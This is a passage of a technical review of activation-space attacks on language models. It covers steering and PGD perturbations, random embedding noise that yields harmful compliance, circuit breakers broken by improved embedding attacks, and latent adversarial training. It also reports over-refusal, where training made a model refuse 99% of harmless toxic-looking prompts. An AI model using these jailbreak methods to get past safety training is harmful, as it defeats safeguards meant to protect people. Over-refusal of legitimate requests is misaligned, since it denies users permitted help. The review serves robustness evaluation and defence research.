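| Model | Entries per activation (d) | Output tokens per attacked token (κ) | Entries needed per output token (d/κ) |
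|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 24 | 21 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 70 | 15 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 128 | 16 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 105 | 24 |
| Phi-1 | 2,048 | 43 | 48 |

When the attacker could change only a fraction f of the activation entries, the maximum length of text they could control shrank in proportion to f. Requiring one perturbation to work on n prompts at once divided that length by n, giving t_max = κfa/n. In Pythia-70M, placing up to 100 unrelated tokens between the attacked activations and the forced text had no visible effect. An attacker who could only replace input tokens in that model, rather than perturb activations, needed to replace about eight to force a single output token.

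*Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (Fort, 2023) set no limit on the norm of the perturbation. The optimiser ran for up to 300 steps without projection, so only the number and size of the steps limited how large the perturbation could get. In one published example, changing 25 of the 1,024 entries of a single token made the model answer "turtle" to a simple sum. The largest change was about 8.2, and the L2 norm of all 25 changes was about 18. The first version of the paper lists size-limited perturbations as future work.

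The law therefore describes how many numbers an attacker must control, and κ can't be converted into a critical budget. The margin model suggests how the two are related. Suppose each of t target tokens has a margin of 8 and a gradient of length 2, and the gradients are all perpendicular. The shortest perturbation that overcomes all the margins has length 4√t, which is 8 for a four-token opening and 40 for 100 dictated tokens. In practice, the opening should require an even smaller perturbation, because once the model has written "Sure", the next few words are already likely.

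## How does harmful compliance change as the budget grows?

Some models go from refusing almost every harmful request to answering almost all of them within one doubling of the budget. The clearest cases are models that researchers deliberately made easy to break. Ordinary safety-trained models have mostly kept refusing under small and moderate perturbations, and very large perturbations increasingly produce nonsense instead of harmful answers. Most published results give a success rate at one budget or a few widely spaced ones, rather than a full curve.

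### An optimised attack at 6%

Jiang and colleagues tested each of their three small models, and an altered version of it that is close to complying, on 100 harmful requests. The table gives the success rates of PGD and random perturbations, both with a length of 6% of the mean activation length. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Version | PGD | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|
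| Gemma 2 2B | Original | 3% (1–8) | 1% (0–5) |
| Gemma 2 2B | Altered | 54% (44–63) | 0% (0–4) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Original | 9% (5–16) | 5% (2–11) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Altered | 86% (78–91) | 1% (0–5) |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | Original | 48% (38–58) | 12% (7–20) |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | Altered | 82% (73–88) | 7% (3–14) |

For the original Gemma and Llama models, the intervals for PGD and random perturbations overlap, so the optimisation may have achieved very little at this budget. The original Qwen model was much less robust. PGD raised its compliance to almost half, while compliance under random perturbations was about the same as the 13% measured without perturbation on a separate set of 60 requests.

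Testing only with random, unoptimised perturbations can be misleading. All three altered models complied slightly less often than the originals under these perturbations, so a tester would have had no reason to suspect the altered models.

### One direction at five strengths

Jiang and colleagues also pushed activations along a fixed direction, from the original model's activations towards those of an openly harmful version, without optimising anything for individual prompts. They tried strengths of 0, 3, 6, 12 and 24% of the mean activation length at a range of layers, on 24 prompts. The models always output the most probable next token and stopped after 128 tokens.

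In this sweep, a 6% push raised the altered Gemma model's compliance from 0% to 96%. The altered Llama model already complied with 75% of prompts at a 3% push, and with 83% at 6%. The altered Qwen model reached 88% compliance with a 6% push at its target layer. The original Gemma and Llama models never exceeded 8% compliance at any layer or push strength, including 24%.

These jumps are weak evidence of how large a push would make an ordinary model comply with harmful requests, because the altered models had learned to comply under a push of exactly 6% in this direction. Llama's compliance at 3% is more surprising.

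The fixed push also provides a check on PGD. On the altered Gemma model, the fixed push succeeded on 96% of prompts, while PGD succeeded on only 54% at the same budget. The prompt sets differ in size, but that can't explain such a large gap, so PGD evidently missed perturbations that would have worked. On the other two altered models, the two methods' success rates were within six percentage points of each other.

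As a control, the sweep also used one random direction per layer at the same strengths. Harmful compliance stayed at 0% in the altered Gemma and Llama models at every strength. In the altered Qwen model, strengths up to 12% produced a compliance rate of at most 12% at any layer, but a strength of 24% raised the highest rate to 92%.

A gradient estimate wouldn't predict this, because with 2,048 entries per activation, a random push at 24% should typically move the margin between refusal and compliance about as much as an optimised push at 0.5%. One random vector per layer isn't enough to tell whether the model responds very differently to large pushes than to small ones, or whether this vector happened to point in an effective direction.

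### What a coarse grid hides

The nonzero strengths in the sweep double at each step. If every prompt on a model switched to compliance at the same strength, the sweep would show 0% compliance at a strength of 3% and 100% at 6%, whether the switch happened at 3.1% or 5.9%. In the altered Llama model, most of the change happened between strengths of 0% and 3%, with no measurements in between.

The small number of prompts adds uncertainty. With 24 prompts, each one changes the measured rate by about four percentage points. A result of 23 out of 24 has a 95% interval of roughly 80% to 99%, and 0 out of 24 is compatible with a true rate of up to 14%.

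For a fixed direction, a tester can find the switching point much more precisely with a few more trials. If a prompt produces a refusal at 3% and a harmful answer at 6%, the tester can try 4.5%, then the middle of whichever half contains the switch, and so on. Five trials narrow the range to about 0.1 percentage points. This assumes that the model keeps complying at every strength above the switching point, which stops being true once the text becomes incoherent.

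### Released models were mostly flat

Jiang and colleagues then tested five released models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 60 harmful requests each. They had no openly harmful version of these models, so they computed the steering direction from the difference between each model's own activations on harmful and harmless prompts. The results are therefore not directly comparable with those of the earlier sweep.

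PGD succeeded on 2% of requests for Gemma-2-9B, 2% for Llama-3-8B, and 0% for a version of Llama-3-8B with extra training to protect its internal states. Random perturbations succeeded on 0%, 5% and 0% respectively, so optimising the perturbations gave no visible advantage.

Qwen2.5-7B was the exception, but only for steering. The 6% steering push raised its compliance from 9 of the 60 requests to 16, and every request that succeeded under the random push also succeeded under steering. The same was true at 12%, where steering succeeded on 11 requests that the random push did not. Compliance does respond to the budget here, but more weakly than in the altered models. PGD reached 23% compliance, against 15% for its random control, a difference that could easily be chance.

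The fifth model, Dolphin-2.9, had already lost most of its refusals and complied with 73% of requests without any attack. PGD raised this to 92%, but random perturbations raised it to 87%. We can therefore learn almost nothing about an attack from a high success rate on such a model.

### Noise as long as the activation

Gu and colleagues got their much higher success rates with random noise that had the same norm as the activation. They describe their Activation Steering Attack as parameter-free because nobody has to choose a strength, but its rescaling step in effect fixes the relative budget at 100%.

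Direction still mattered at this size. A single gradient-based step, rescaled the same way, raised the success rate at the most vulnerable layer from 45% to 74% on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and from 41% to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Computing the gradient from a refusal instead of a harmful opening gave rates of 28% on Qwen and 49% on Llama.

These gradient results are hard to interpret because the formula, as printed, moves the activation in the direction that increases the loss on the harmful opening, which should make that opening less likely. The paper may have omitted a minus sign. But a gradient doesn't reliably predict the effect of a step this long, so the attack might work for some other reason.

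The results for random perturbations also depend on how successes are counted and on the random draw. The headline rates of 89% and 96% allow one attempt at every layer. If those attempts were independent, a success rate of only 8% to 10% per layer would produce them. The attempts aren't independent, because the same prompts tend to fail at several layers, but the extra attempts still raise the total. With three different seeds, the rate at the most vulnerable layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was 42%, 56% and 65%.

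In one experiment on 20 samples, Gu and colleagues varied the perturbation's length from zero to the full activation length. They found that as the length grew, the model's original reply became unlikely faster along the gradient than along a random direction, but they didn't measure how often the model complied at each length.

The test without rescaling gives some idea of what happens beyond 100%. The raw noise has a standard deviation of 1 per entry, so its length is about 64 in Llama-3.1-8B. A typical activation at layer 20 has a length of about 20, according to the earlier estimate from a related model, so the raw noise is roughly three times as long. The raw noise made the model's replies incoherent, whereas replies with the rescaled noise had slightly lower perplexity than replies with no attack.

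In Qwen-2.5-7B, the raw noise has a length of about 60, close to the estimated activation length of 51. Rescaling therefore changes little, which would explain why leaving it out ruined Llama's text but not Qwen's. The estimates are rough because activation lengths vary by layer, but they suggest that Llama's text broke down at a noise length between one and three times the activation length.

### Steering for other purposes

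Developers can also shift refusals by accident. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested vectors meant to strengthen or weaken nine traits, including sycophancy, openness and self-awareness, on six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They built each vector from the average difference between activations on paired answers that did and did not show the trait, then added it to the model's activations with multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5.

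On plain harmful requests, steering typically changed the compliance rate by less than 15 percentage points. Its effect was much larger when the prompt also included a simple attack, such as an instruction not to apologise. Some vectors then raised compliance by up to 57 points, while others lowered it by up to 50. Reversing the sign of a vector roughly reversed its effect.

A vector's effect depended most on how far it pointed along the model's refusal direction, the average difference between the model's activations on harmful and harmless requests. With one of the prompt attacks, this overlap explained at least 85% of the variation in the vectors' effects on five of the six models. But removing the overlapping part typically reduced the effects by only 15% to 25%. Refusal probably depends on more than one direction, and later layers may restore some of the removed part.

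These curves are hard to compare across models, because a multiplier of 1 can be a different fraction of a typical activation's length for each trait and model. Li and colleagues found that the link between overlap and compliance was steeper in larger Qwen models and concluded that those models are more sensitive. Another possible explanation is that the larger models' vectors are longer relative to their activations.

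A follow-up gives this worry some support. In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) trained a correction to the vectors using a multiplier of 0.5 for two models, but 0.25 for Qwen2.5-14B because its activations are larger. They confirmed that ordinary steering weakens refusals, with average compliance across their tests rising from 24.5% to 35.0% on Qwen2.5-7B, from 9.0% to 26.8% on Qwen2.5-14B, and from 1.5% to 12.5% on Llama-3.1-8B.

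A vector designed to break refusals doesn't always do better. Chia and Pan (2025), in *Probing Latent Subspaces in LLM for AI Security*, derived one from the difference between successful and failed jailbreak prompts and added it at a single layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They selected 99 prompts on which it had worked in two initial trials, then ran five more trials with the vector and ten without. The vector made a statistically significant difference on only nine prompts. At their threshold, chance alone could produce up to about five such results in 99 tests.

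Chia and Pan also shuffled the vector's entries, which keeps its length but changes its direction, and found no significant effect on those nine prompts. This is a well-matched control, although it used only five trials per prompt. They report results for only one strength, so their result doesn't show whether a longer vector would have worked on more of the 99 prompts.

### Where more noise means fewer harmful answers

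The best evidence on what happens past the transition comes from *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations* (Dubey, Chatziafratis and colleagues, 2026), which added independent random noise to the embedding of every prompt token. The study tested six open models on 100 harmful requests, with 20 replies per request at each noise level. It classified each reply as safe, unsafe or degenerate. Degenerate replies were mostly unrelated, nonsensical or endlessly repeating text.

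As the noise grew, the share of unsafe replies rose to a peak and then fell, while degenerate replies became common. The peak was sharp on three models and much broader on Phi-4-mini. Some replies remained safe even under heavy noise, and at a given noise level the same request could produce refusal, compliance or nonsense.

An optimised attack with a larger budget can still use a small perturbation, but random noise almost always gets larger as the noise level rises, so it exceeds the sizes that worked best.

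At its best noise level, the attack eventually produced an unsafe reply to every request on every model. The table shows how many runs this took. The second column gives the share of requests that produced an unsafe reply in 20 runs without noise.

| Model | Broken without noise | Average runs to first unsafe reply | Most runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8% | 1.8 | 16 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13% | 9.0 | 160 |
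| Phi-4-mini | 16% | 1.7 | 14 |
| GLM-4-9B | 56% | 1.4 | 8 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 97% | 1.7 | 15 |
| Mistral-7B | 99% | 1.6 | 12 |

The last two models hardly refused to begin with, so their results are weak evidence about refusals. For Llama-3.1-8B, an average of 1.8 runs implies that at least about 55% of individual replies were unsafe at the best noise level. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the average implies a lower bound of only about 11%.

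The perfect score also depends on what counts as unsafe. Several of the requests on which only this attack succeeded were for personalised medical treatment plans or investment recommendations. Answering these breaks the benchmark's rules, but may be much less dangerous than giving instructions for a weapon.

The best noise level ranged from 6% to 240% of the length of the embeddings, depending on the model. Even a relative budget therefore doesn't put these models on a common scale, although the 6% figure comes from a model that rarely refused even without noise.

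### How much a model can lose before its text suffers

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?*, found a similar breaking point while trying to make models less toxic. They identified a set of directions linked to toxic words and removed a fraction β of the activation's component along them. Mistral-7B's perplexity on Wikipedia text stayed close to normal at small and moderate values of β, then rose sharply once β reached about 0.7.

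The method removes a fraction β of the activation's component in 1,024 of this model's 4,096 directions, so the perturbation's length also depends on how much of the activation lies in those directions. If the activation were spread evenly over all directions, that component would be half as long as the activation, and β = 0.7 would give a perturbation 35% as long as the activation. If the activation lay entirely within the 1,024 directions, the perturbation would be 70% as long.

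Strong removal damaged the text more in early and middle layers than in late ones. This makes sense because every layer after an early change has to work with the damaged activation. The paper is inconsistent about how serious the damage was. Its main text reports that perplexity stayed below 10 at all layers and strengths, but its appendix describes dramatic increases and extreme outliers.

Measured toxicity kept falling as β increased, even after perplexity rose sharply. A tester who looked only at toxicity would have concluded that the strongest setting was best. Tests of harmful compliance can mislead in the same way if nobody checks whether the model can still write normally.

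### Why random noise worked at the embeddings

Random perturbations did almost nothing in most of Jiang and colleagues' tests, but Dubey and colleagues used them to jailbreak all six of their models. The most important difference is probably the size of the perturbations relative to the vectors they were added to. The random control in Jiang and colleagues' PGD test was 6% as long as a typical activation, while Dubey and colleagues' most effective noise was more than twice as long as the embeddings on three of the six models.

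This is possible because the noise is added to the embeddings, which are often very short compared with later activations. Noise can therefore overwhelm them while remaining small in absolute terms, and because it distorts the input to the first layer, it can affect everything that later layers compute. On one of those three models, the noise was about twice as long as an embedding but only about 5% as long as the estimated activation at a middle layer. If added at that layer, it would have been about as small as the control that failed.

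A model can still understand a request under noise twice as long as its embeddings. Random noise spreads over thousands of directions, so it overlaps little with any one of them. Suppose embeddings have 4,096 entries and length 1, and the noise has length 2. The noise then typically changes the component along any given token's direction by only about 0.03. Even the largest accidental overlap with 128,000 unrelated tokens would be around 0.15, while the overlap with the original token would stay close to 1, so a model can in principle still work out which token it received. It is an open question why the noise disrupts the model's refusals more easily than its understanding of the request.

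Sampling repeatedly also helps the attacker. Dubey and colleagues counted a request as broken if any run produced an unsafe reply. An attack that works 5% of the time has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent runs. Repeated sampling matters most for Qwen2.5-1.5B, where the attack often needed many attempts, and less for Llama-3.1-8B, where more than half of single replies were already unsafe.

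Sampling gives the attacker another advantage. Jiang and colleagues' sweep used only the most probable next token, so a compliant opening with a 20% chance would never appear if a refusal had the other 80%. Under Dubey and colleagues' sampling settings, the same opening would appear in about 12% of runs, with a 92% chance of appearing at least once in 20 runs. But sampling alone can't explain Dubey and colleagues' results on the three safest models, which gave unsafe replies to only 8% to 16% of requests in 20 runs without noise.

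Both groups perturbed every prompt token, so the choice of tokens doesn't explain the difference between them. That choice does matter when comparing the embedding noise with single-token attacks, because noise on every token can disturb whichever words the refusal depends on.

### Scoring replies that have fallen apart

A harmful compliance rate is easy to misread once some replies are broken, because studies count those replies differently.

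| Study | Judge | How a broken reply counts |
|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | HarmBench classifier | As harmful or not harmful, with no third option |
| Gu and colleagues | QwQ-32B | As safe, unless it is relevant and harmful |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | Not at all: the rate leaves it out |
| Dubey and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | As degenerate, unless it contains harmful content |

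Suppose a model gives 30 harmful replies and 70 refusals, and a larger perturbation turns 40 of the refusals into nonsense. The harmful compliance rate stays at 30% if nonsense counts as safe. If nonsense is excluded, the rate rises to 30 out of 60, or 50%, although the model gives no more harmful replies than before. The choice had little effect on Li and colleagues' results, since fewer than 5% of replies were incomprehensible in 99.8% of their result files. It could badly distort a curve that extends to much larger budgets.

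Counting nonsense replies as safe also makes a drop in compliance ambiguous. If compliance falls from 60% to 20% at a larger budget, the model may have become safer, or it may have lost the ability to write. Distinguishing the two requires knowing the share of nonsense replies.

When Jiang and colleagues copied hidden states from one model into another, they used a simple rule to check whether the replies were coherent. A reply had to be long enough, consist mostly of ordinary characters, use a reasonable variety of words and not repeat the same three-word sequences too often. At least 98% of replies passed. They don't report this check for the steering sweep, so it can't confirm that the altered Qwen model's replies were still coherent when a random push made it comply with 92% of prompts.

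Perplexity is a useful second check, but it can miss replies that repeat one sentence forever, because such text is very predictable and can have low perplexity. A rule against repetition catches these replies. Neither check measures whether a fluent reply answers the request, and a judge may also wrongly accept text that uses the right words without making sense.

There is little direct evidence on how often judges make this mistake under activation attacks. Gu and colleagues checked their judge against human labels only on replies that apparently came from an unperturbed model. Chia and Pan noticed that GPT-4o's labels varied considerably on ambiguous replies. Dubey and colleagues checked most thoroughly, reading every reply their judge had marked unsafe and a sample of the others. They report no errors in that sample.

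Their categories may still miss some harm. Under noise, models sometimes answered in another language, and these replies counted as degenerate unless they contained harmful content. Dubey and colleagues note that such replies often turn out to be unsafe when translated. If the judge missed harmful content in some of them, the real fall in harmful answers at high noise levels was smaller than the measured one.

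## Does a failed attack show that the model is robust?

A budget limits how far an attacker may move the activations, but the optimiser determines how well the attacker searches within that limit. If PGD breaks 5% of prompts at a given budget, we can't tell from the success rate alone whether the other 95% have no harmful perturbation within the budget or the search missed it. A search can miss a harmful perturbation because it stopped too early, started in a bad place or followed a misleading gradient.

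Researchers have often concluded that a model was robust because a weak attack failed to break it. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) write in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* that only a handful of the hundreds of proposed defences lived up to their claims. Most of these cases involve image classifiers, but a similar one involving language models followed in 2024.

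### The circuit-breaker case

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B so that harmful text would produce activations roughly perpendicular to the original model's. This should prevent the model from finishing a harmful answer, whichever attack caused it to start one. Their tests included an embedding attack, which appends extra vectors to the prompt's token embeddings and optimises them to make an affirmative opening more likely. The attack succeeded on 15.7% of harmful requests for Mistral and 9.6% for Llama, compared with 92.1% and 80.4% without circuit breakers.

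The attack had no stated size limit. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, found the low rates suspicious because unlimited attacks on image classifiers should always succeed. They made three changes to the attack, without any further tuning:

- They replaced the optimiser, because the original one was very sensitive to its step size.
- They started the search from meaningful text. The original search started from filler, and the models went back to writing filler after the affirmative opening.
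- They generated and judged 20 replies over the course of each attack. The attack optimises only the opening, so the vectors that make the opening most probable don't necessarily produce the most harmful reply.

The first two changes needed no extra computation and raised the success rates to 57.2% and 51.7%. With all three changes, the attack succeeded on every request for both models.

Part of the last increase comes from having more replies per request, since a request counted as broken if any of its 20 replies was harmful. The judge also had 20 chances per request to make a mistake. Schwinn and Geisler checked 20 replies by hand and found one that the judge had wrongly marked as harmful, though other replies to the same request did answer it.

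The improved attack also succeeded every time on three models without circuit breakers, so it can't show whether circuit breakers help. They might force an attacker to use larger perturbations, but only an attack that limits or measures perturbation size could show this.

### Rankings that depend on the attack settings

Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, compared circuit breakers with RepBend, a later defence that extends the same idea. They used 41 harmful requests and attacked Llama-3-8B's embeddings in six configurations, which differed in step size, starting text and stopping rule. They used two judges: the HarmBench classifier, which gives a yes-or-no verdict, and StrongREJECT, which gives a score from 0 to 1. They counted StrongREJECT scores above 0.5 as harmful.

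| Attack | Judge | Circuit breakers | RepBend |
|---|---|---|---|
| One configuration | StrongREJECT | 2% | 20% |
| Another configuration | StrongREJECT | 12% | 2% |
| Best of all six | StrongREJECT | 29% | 39% |
| Best of all six | HarmBench | 90% | 73% |

The defences rank in opposite order in the first two rows. The counts are small (one request against eight, then five against one), and the second gap could be due to chance. Still, a researcher who ran only one of these configurations could have reported either defence as the clear winner, depending on which configuration they chose.

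By StrongREJECT, no single configuration broke circuit breakers on more than 12% of requests, but at least one of the six succeeded on 29%. Different settings evidently work on different requests, so each run misses perturbations that another run finds. (Judge errors also accumulate over six tries and may explain some of the increase.)

The choice of judge also reverses the ranking. Simko and colleagues think that the HarmBench judge often scores a reply by its opening words, even if the rest is nonsense. Circuit breakers can turn harmful answers into nonsense, so this error would make them look worse than they are. Schwinn and Geisler also used the HarmBench judge, so their 100% may include some useless replies, although their manual check found few errors.

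Simko and colleagues' own defence held the StrongREJECT rate to 12%, or 5% with adversarial training added. They warn that attackers who try more configurations or make more attempts could reach high success rates against it too.

### Signs of a weak search

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes several signs that an attack on an image classifier isn't working properly. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) includes them in a longer checklist, most of which also applies to activation attacks.

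An attack's success rate shouldn't fall as ε grows, since a larger budget includes every smaller one. With language models, a fall can have a harmless explanation. An attack with a larger budget may make the opening it targets more probable but garble the rest of the reply. A tester can correct for this by counting a success at one budget as a success at every larger budget.

Without a limit on the perturbation, an attack's success rate should approach 100%. The developers of AI-Guardian, a defence for image classifiers, reported success rates below 30% even when the attacker could change each pixel by twice its full range. Their plots also showed success rates falling at some larger budgets. *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (2023) describes a better attack that produced the attacker's chosen label 92% of the time with an eighth of that distortion.

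Even an unlimited attack may not reach 100% success at producing harmful replies. If a language model never learned a dangerous fact, there may be no hidden state from which it would state that fact. Image classifiers don't have this problem, because they always have to pick a label and an unlimited attacker can swap in a picture from another class. The affirmative opening is therefore a better target for this check. Fort's unlimited attacks could force more than 100 random tokens by changing one token's activation, so an unlimited attack that can't force a few ordinary words has almost certainly gone wrong.

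More steps and restarts should eventually stop helping. Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps and checking that the success rate stays the same. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) automates a similar check by tracking the lowest loss so far and flagging the attack if the last ten steps still account for at least 1% of the total improvement. The paper mentions two defences that their developers had tested with only seven and ten steps of PGD. Jiang and colleagues used ten to sixteen steps, so the 3% and 9% they measured on the original Gemma and Llama models might rise with a longer search.

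Pintor and colleagues also found that the PGD code in four popular software libraries returned the last perturbation it tried, even if an earlier one had worked. Schwinn and Geisler's third change guards against a similar mistake by judging the model's replies throughout the attack, not just at the end.

A report should give the length of each perturbation alongside the budget. If the budget is 6 and the failed perturbations have length 2, a larger budget probably won't help, and the tester should look for a problem with the step size or the gradient. If they all have length 6, the budget may be too small. If a perturbation of length 2 succeeds, a budget of 2 would have been enough. For attacks with no budget, Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the perturbation size instead of the success rate, which should be 100% anyway.

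An attack can pass such checks and still be too weak. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) examines a defence that injects random noise into the network. The defence showed none of the five usual warning signs, but an attack that averaged the gradient over the noise broke it. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) reports four more defences that passed the checks although their robustness was overestimated. Against one of them, PGD succeeded on 40% of images, random perturbations succeeded on none, and an unlimited attack succeeded on all, as the checks require.

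### Planting a weakness for the attack to find

Zimmermann and colleagues propose testing the attack on a model with a known weakness. For each image, they replace only the network's last layer, training the new one to distinguish slightly altered copies of the image from copies altered by the full budget. If the new layer separates the two groups perfectly, every copy in the second group is a successful perturbation within the budget. They then run the original attack on this modified network, along with a random search to see how hard the test is.

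An attack that finds nothing here is too weak to support a claim that the original network is robust. The attacks used to evaluate 11 of 13 published defences failed this test. Later attacks had already broken nine of those 11, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two.

Jiang and colleagues' altered models can serve the same purpose, because they learned to comply after a known perturbation. On the altered Gemma model, PGD missed this weakness on roughly four prompts in ten. Its 3% success rate on the original Gemma is therefore weak evidence that the other 97% of prompts were safe at this budget.

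### Searching for the smallest successful perturbation

A minimum-norm attack doesn't need a budget in advance. It searches for the shortest perturbation that works:

minimise ‖δ‖ such that the model complies at h + δ.

A prompt's critical budget is the length of the shortest perturbation that works. One way to estimate it is to repeat an ordinary attack at different budgets, as *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) does with a binary search over ε, where each attack halves the remaining range. If an attack misses a perturbation that would have worked, the search moves to larger budgets and the final estimate is too high.

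Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019), in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, start from a success instead. For image classifiers, their attack works as follows:

1. Find any input that succeeds, however far it is from the original.
2. Search along the line between the two inputs for the boundary where the model's answer changes.
3. Use the gradient to estimate the direction of the boundary, and take a short step along it that brings the input closer to the original.
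4. Repeat the third step until the distance stops shrinking.

The gradient is usually informative near the boundary. This could be an advantage for language models, because activation plateaus can make the gradient nearly useless close to the original activation, where PGD starts. The method needs a differentiable boundary, such as the point where the refusal and the compliant opening become equally probable. A judge's verdict on a whole reply doesn't provide one, so the tester would still have to generate replies and check them.

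The length of a successful perturbation is only an upper bound on the critical budget, because a shorter one may exist that the attack didn't find. On one classifier of handwritten digits, Brendel and colleagues' attack found a median L2 distance of 1.15, while two older attacks found 1.59 and 3.24. A tester with only the weakest attack would have thought the model almost three times as robust.

Combining attacks gives a tighter upper bound on each prompt's critical budget. If one attack breaks two prompts at lengths 3 and 5, and another breaks them at 4 and 2, the prompts' critical budgets are at most 3 and 2. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) combines 102 attacks on image classifiers in this way and scores each one by how close it comes to the best combined result. The same attack scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues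 often trace such differences to details like the number of restarts or the choice of loss.

### Compute is a second budget

Most attacks succeed more often with more steps, restarts and replies, so the success rate depends on compute as well as ε. An attack with 16 steps takes 16 forward and 16 backward passes through the model. An attack with 20 restarts of 100 steps takes 2,000 of each, 125 times as many. If a tester uses the short attack on one model and the long one on another, any difference in success rate may be due entirely to the attacks.

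Cinà and colleagues give every attack the same total number of forward and backward passes. This is fairer than counting steps, because some attacks compute several gradients per step. For language models, the total should also include the passes used to produce replies, since the model runs once for each token it generates.

The number of queries allowed can change how two attacks compare. Brendel and colleagues' L2 attack came close to its final result within 10 to 20 queries, while an older attack often needed several hundred. If each gets only 20, the older attack looks much weaker than it would with more. Similarly, a defence that only slows the search will look robust when few queries are allowed, but will lose its advantage as the number of queries grows.

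Attacks with a fixed number of passes are suitable for comparing models, but claiming that a model is robust at some ε requires running the attack until more passes stop raising its success rate. A plot of success rate against the number of passes, with ε held constant, serves both purposes.

### What certified bounds would add

A mathematical proof can give a lower bound on the critical budget. If a proof shows that no perturbation of length 1 or less succeeds, and an attack succeeds at length 3, the critical budget lies between 1 and 3.

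For each layer, certification methods compute a region that contains every result the permitted activations could produce. If the refusal is more probable than the compliant opening throughout the final region, no attack within the budget can make the compliant opening more probable. The regions also include results that no permitted activation could produce, and this excess can grow from layer to layer, so a prompt that can't be certified isn't necessarily vulnerable.

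Zhang and colleagues extended their method from BERT-tiny to versions of GPT-2 with 124 million and 355 million parameters. On the larger version, they certified 41.1% of cases as stable, while an intensive search using random sampling and PGD failed to break 90.9%. The true share of stable cases should lie between these figures. Each sample took about 45 minutes.

Many of their certificates concern attention, such as which token an attention head weights most. None concerns refusals, and the budgets are tiny. At depth, the bounds rely on an error estimated from samples and multiplied by a safety factor, so they are weaker than a complete proof. Even the smallest model that Jiang and colleagues attacked is several times as large as the 355-million-parameter GPT-2. A certificate covers only the input it was made for, as Carlini and colleagues point out, so certifying 1,000 refusals would prove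 nothing about the next request.

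## Which budgets do defences train against, and does the protection carry over to text?

A developer can run activation attacks during fine-tuning so that the model learns to keep refusing when its hidden states are perturbed. The budget determines which perturbations the model learns to resist, but the aim is usually to protect it against harmful prompts, which have no such budget.

### An attack inside the training loop

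Casper and colleagues write the objective of latent adversarial training as

min_θ Σᵢ max_{‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε} L(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ).

Here f is the part of the model before the attacked layer, g is the part after it, and θ stands for the weights of both. L is the loss on the desired reply yᵢ to the prompt xᵢ. The inner part (max) is an attack within the budget, and the outer part (min) changes the weights to undo its effect. A typical round of training works like this:

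1. Run a harmful request through the model and use PGD to find a perturbation within ε that makes a bad reply likely.
2. Keep the perturbation in place and adjust the weights so that a refusal becomes more likely.
3. Adjust the weights on ordinary conversations, without a perturbation, so that the model stays useful.
4. Start again with a new perturbation, because the old one may no longer work on the changed weights.

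Casper and colleagues train against an untargeted attack, which pushes the model away from the good reply in any direction. Sheshadri and colleagues compared this with training against their own attack, which pushes the model towards a harmful reply. Untargeted training protected about as well as targeted training against some text attacks and much worse against others.

Xhonneux and colleagues perturb only the token embeddings. They call this continuous adversarial training because an embedding can take any value, whereas a text attack must choose from a fixed list of tokens. Their attack takes ten forward and ten backward passes per example, compared with 2,565 forward and five backward passes for an earlier method that trains against text attacks.

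### Too small and too large

If ε is below nearly every prompt's critical budget, the model still refuses during the attack, and the outer update has almost nothing to correct. The training then amounts to ordinary fine-tuning on refusals. Xhonneux and colleagues tested the extreme case by training without the attack. They then attacked the trained models with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a text attack that searches for a string of tokens to append to the request. GCG's success rate fell by 2.5 percentage points on Gemma and rose by 2.5 on Phi-3-Mini, a change of one request out of 40 in each case.

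Ordinary refusal training is sometimes more effective than this. In Sheshadri and colleagues' tests on Llama-3-8B, it cut GCG's success rate from 20% to 4%, and adding attacks on the embeddings and hidden states during training cut it to 1%. Adding these attacks helped more against PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewording the request, lowering its success rate from 14% with refusal training alone to 3%.

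If ε is too large, the training can teach the model to refuse from activations that harmless requests produce. Suppose a harmful request and a harmless one produce activations 5 apart at the attacked layer. With ε = 6, the attack can move the harmful request's activation onto the harmless one's, and the outer update then trains the model to refuse from there. Training on ordinary conversations teaches the model to answer from that same activation, so it can satisfy both only if other tokens or layers still distinguish the requests. The conflict probably first affects harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a Linux process.

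Standard benchmarks can miss this damage because their questions don't look dangerous. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) therefore used 1,000 harmless prompts that seem toxic. The original Qwen3-8B refused 53% of them, and standard latent adversarial training raised the refusal rate to 99%. The study's own method also attacks hidden states, but trains the model to disagree with 66 statements such as "I insult people". It raised the refusal rate only to 66%, yet reduced harmful compliance to a similarly low level. Over-refusal thus depends on what the model learns to say under attack as well as on ε.

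### How results changed with ε

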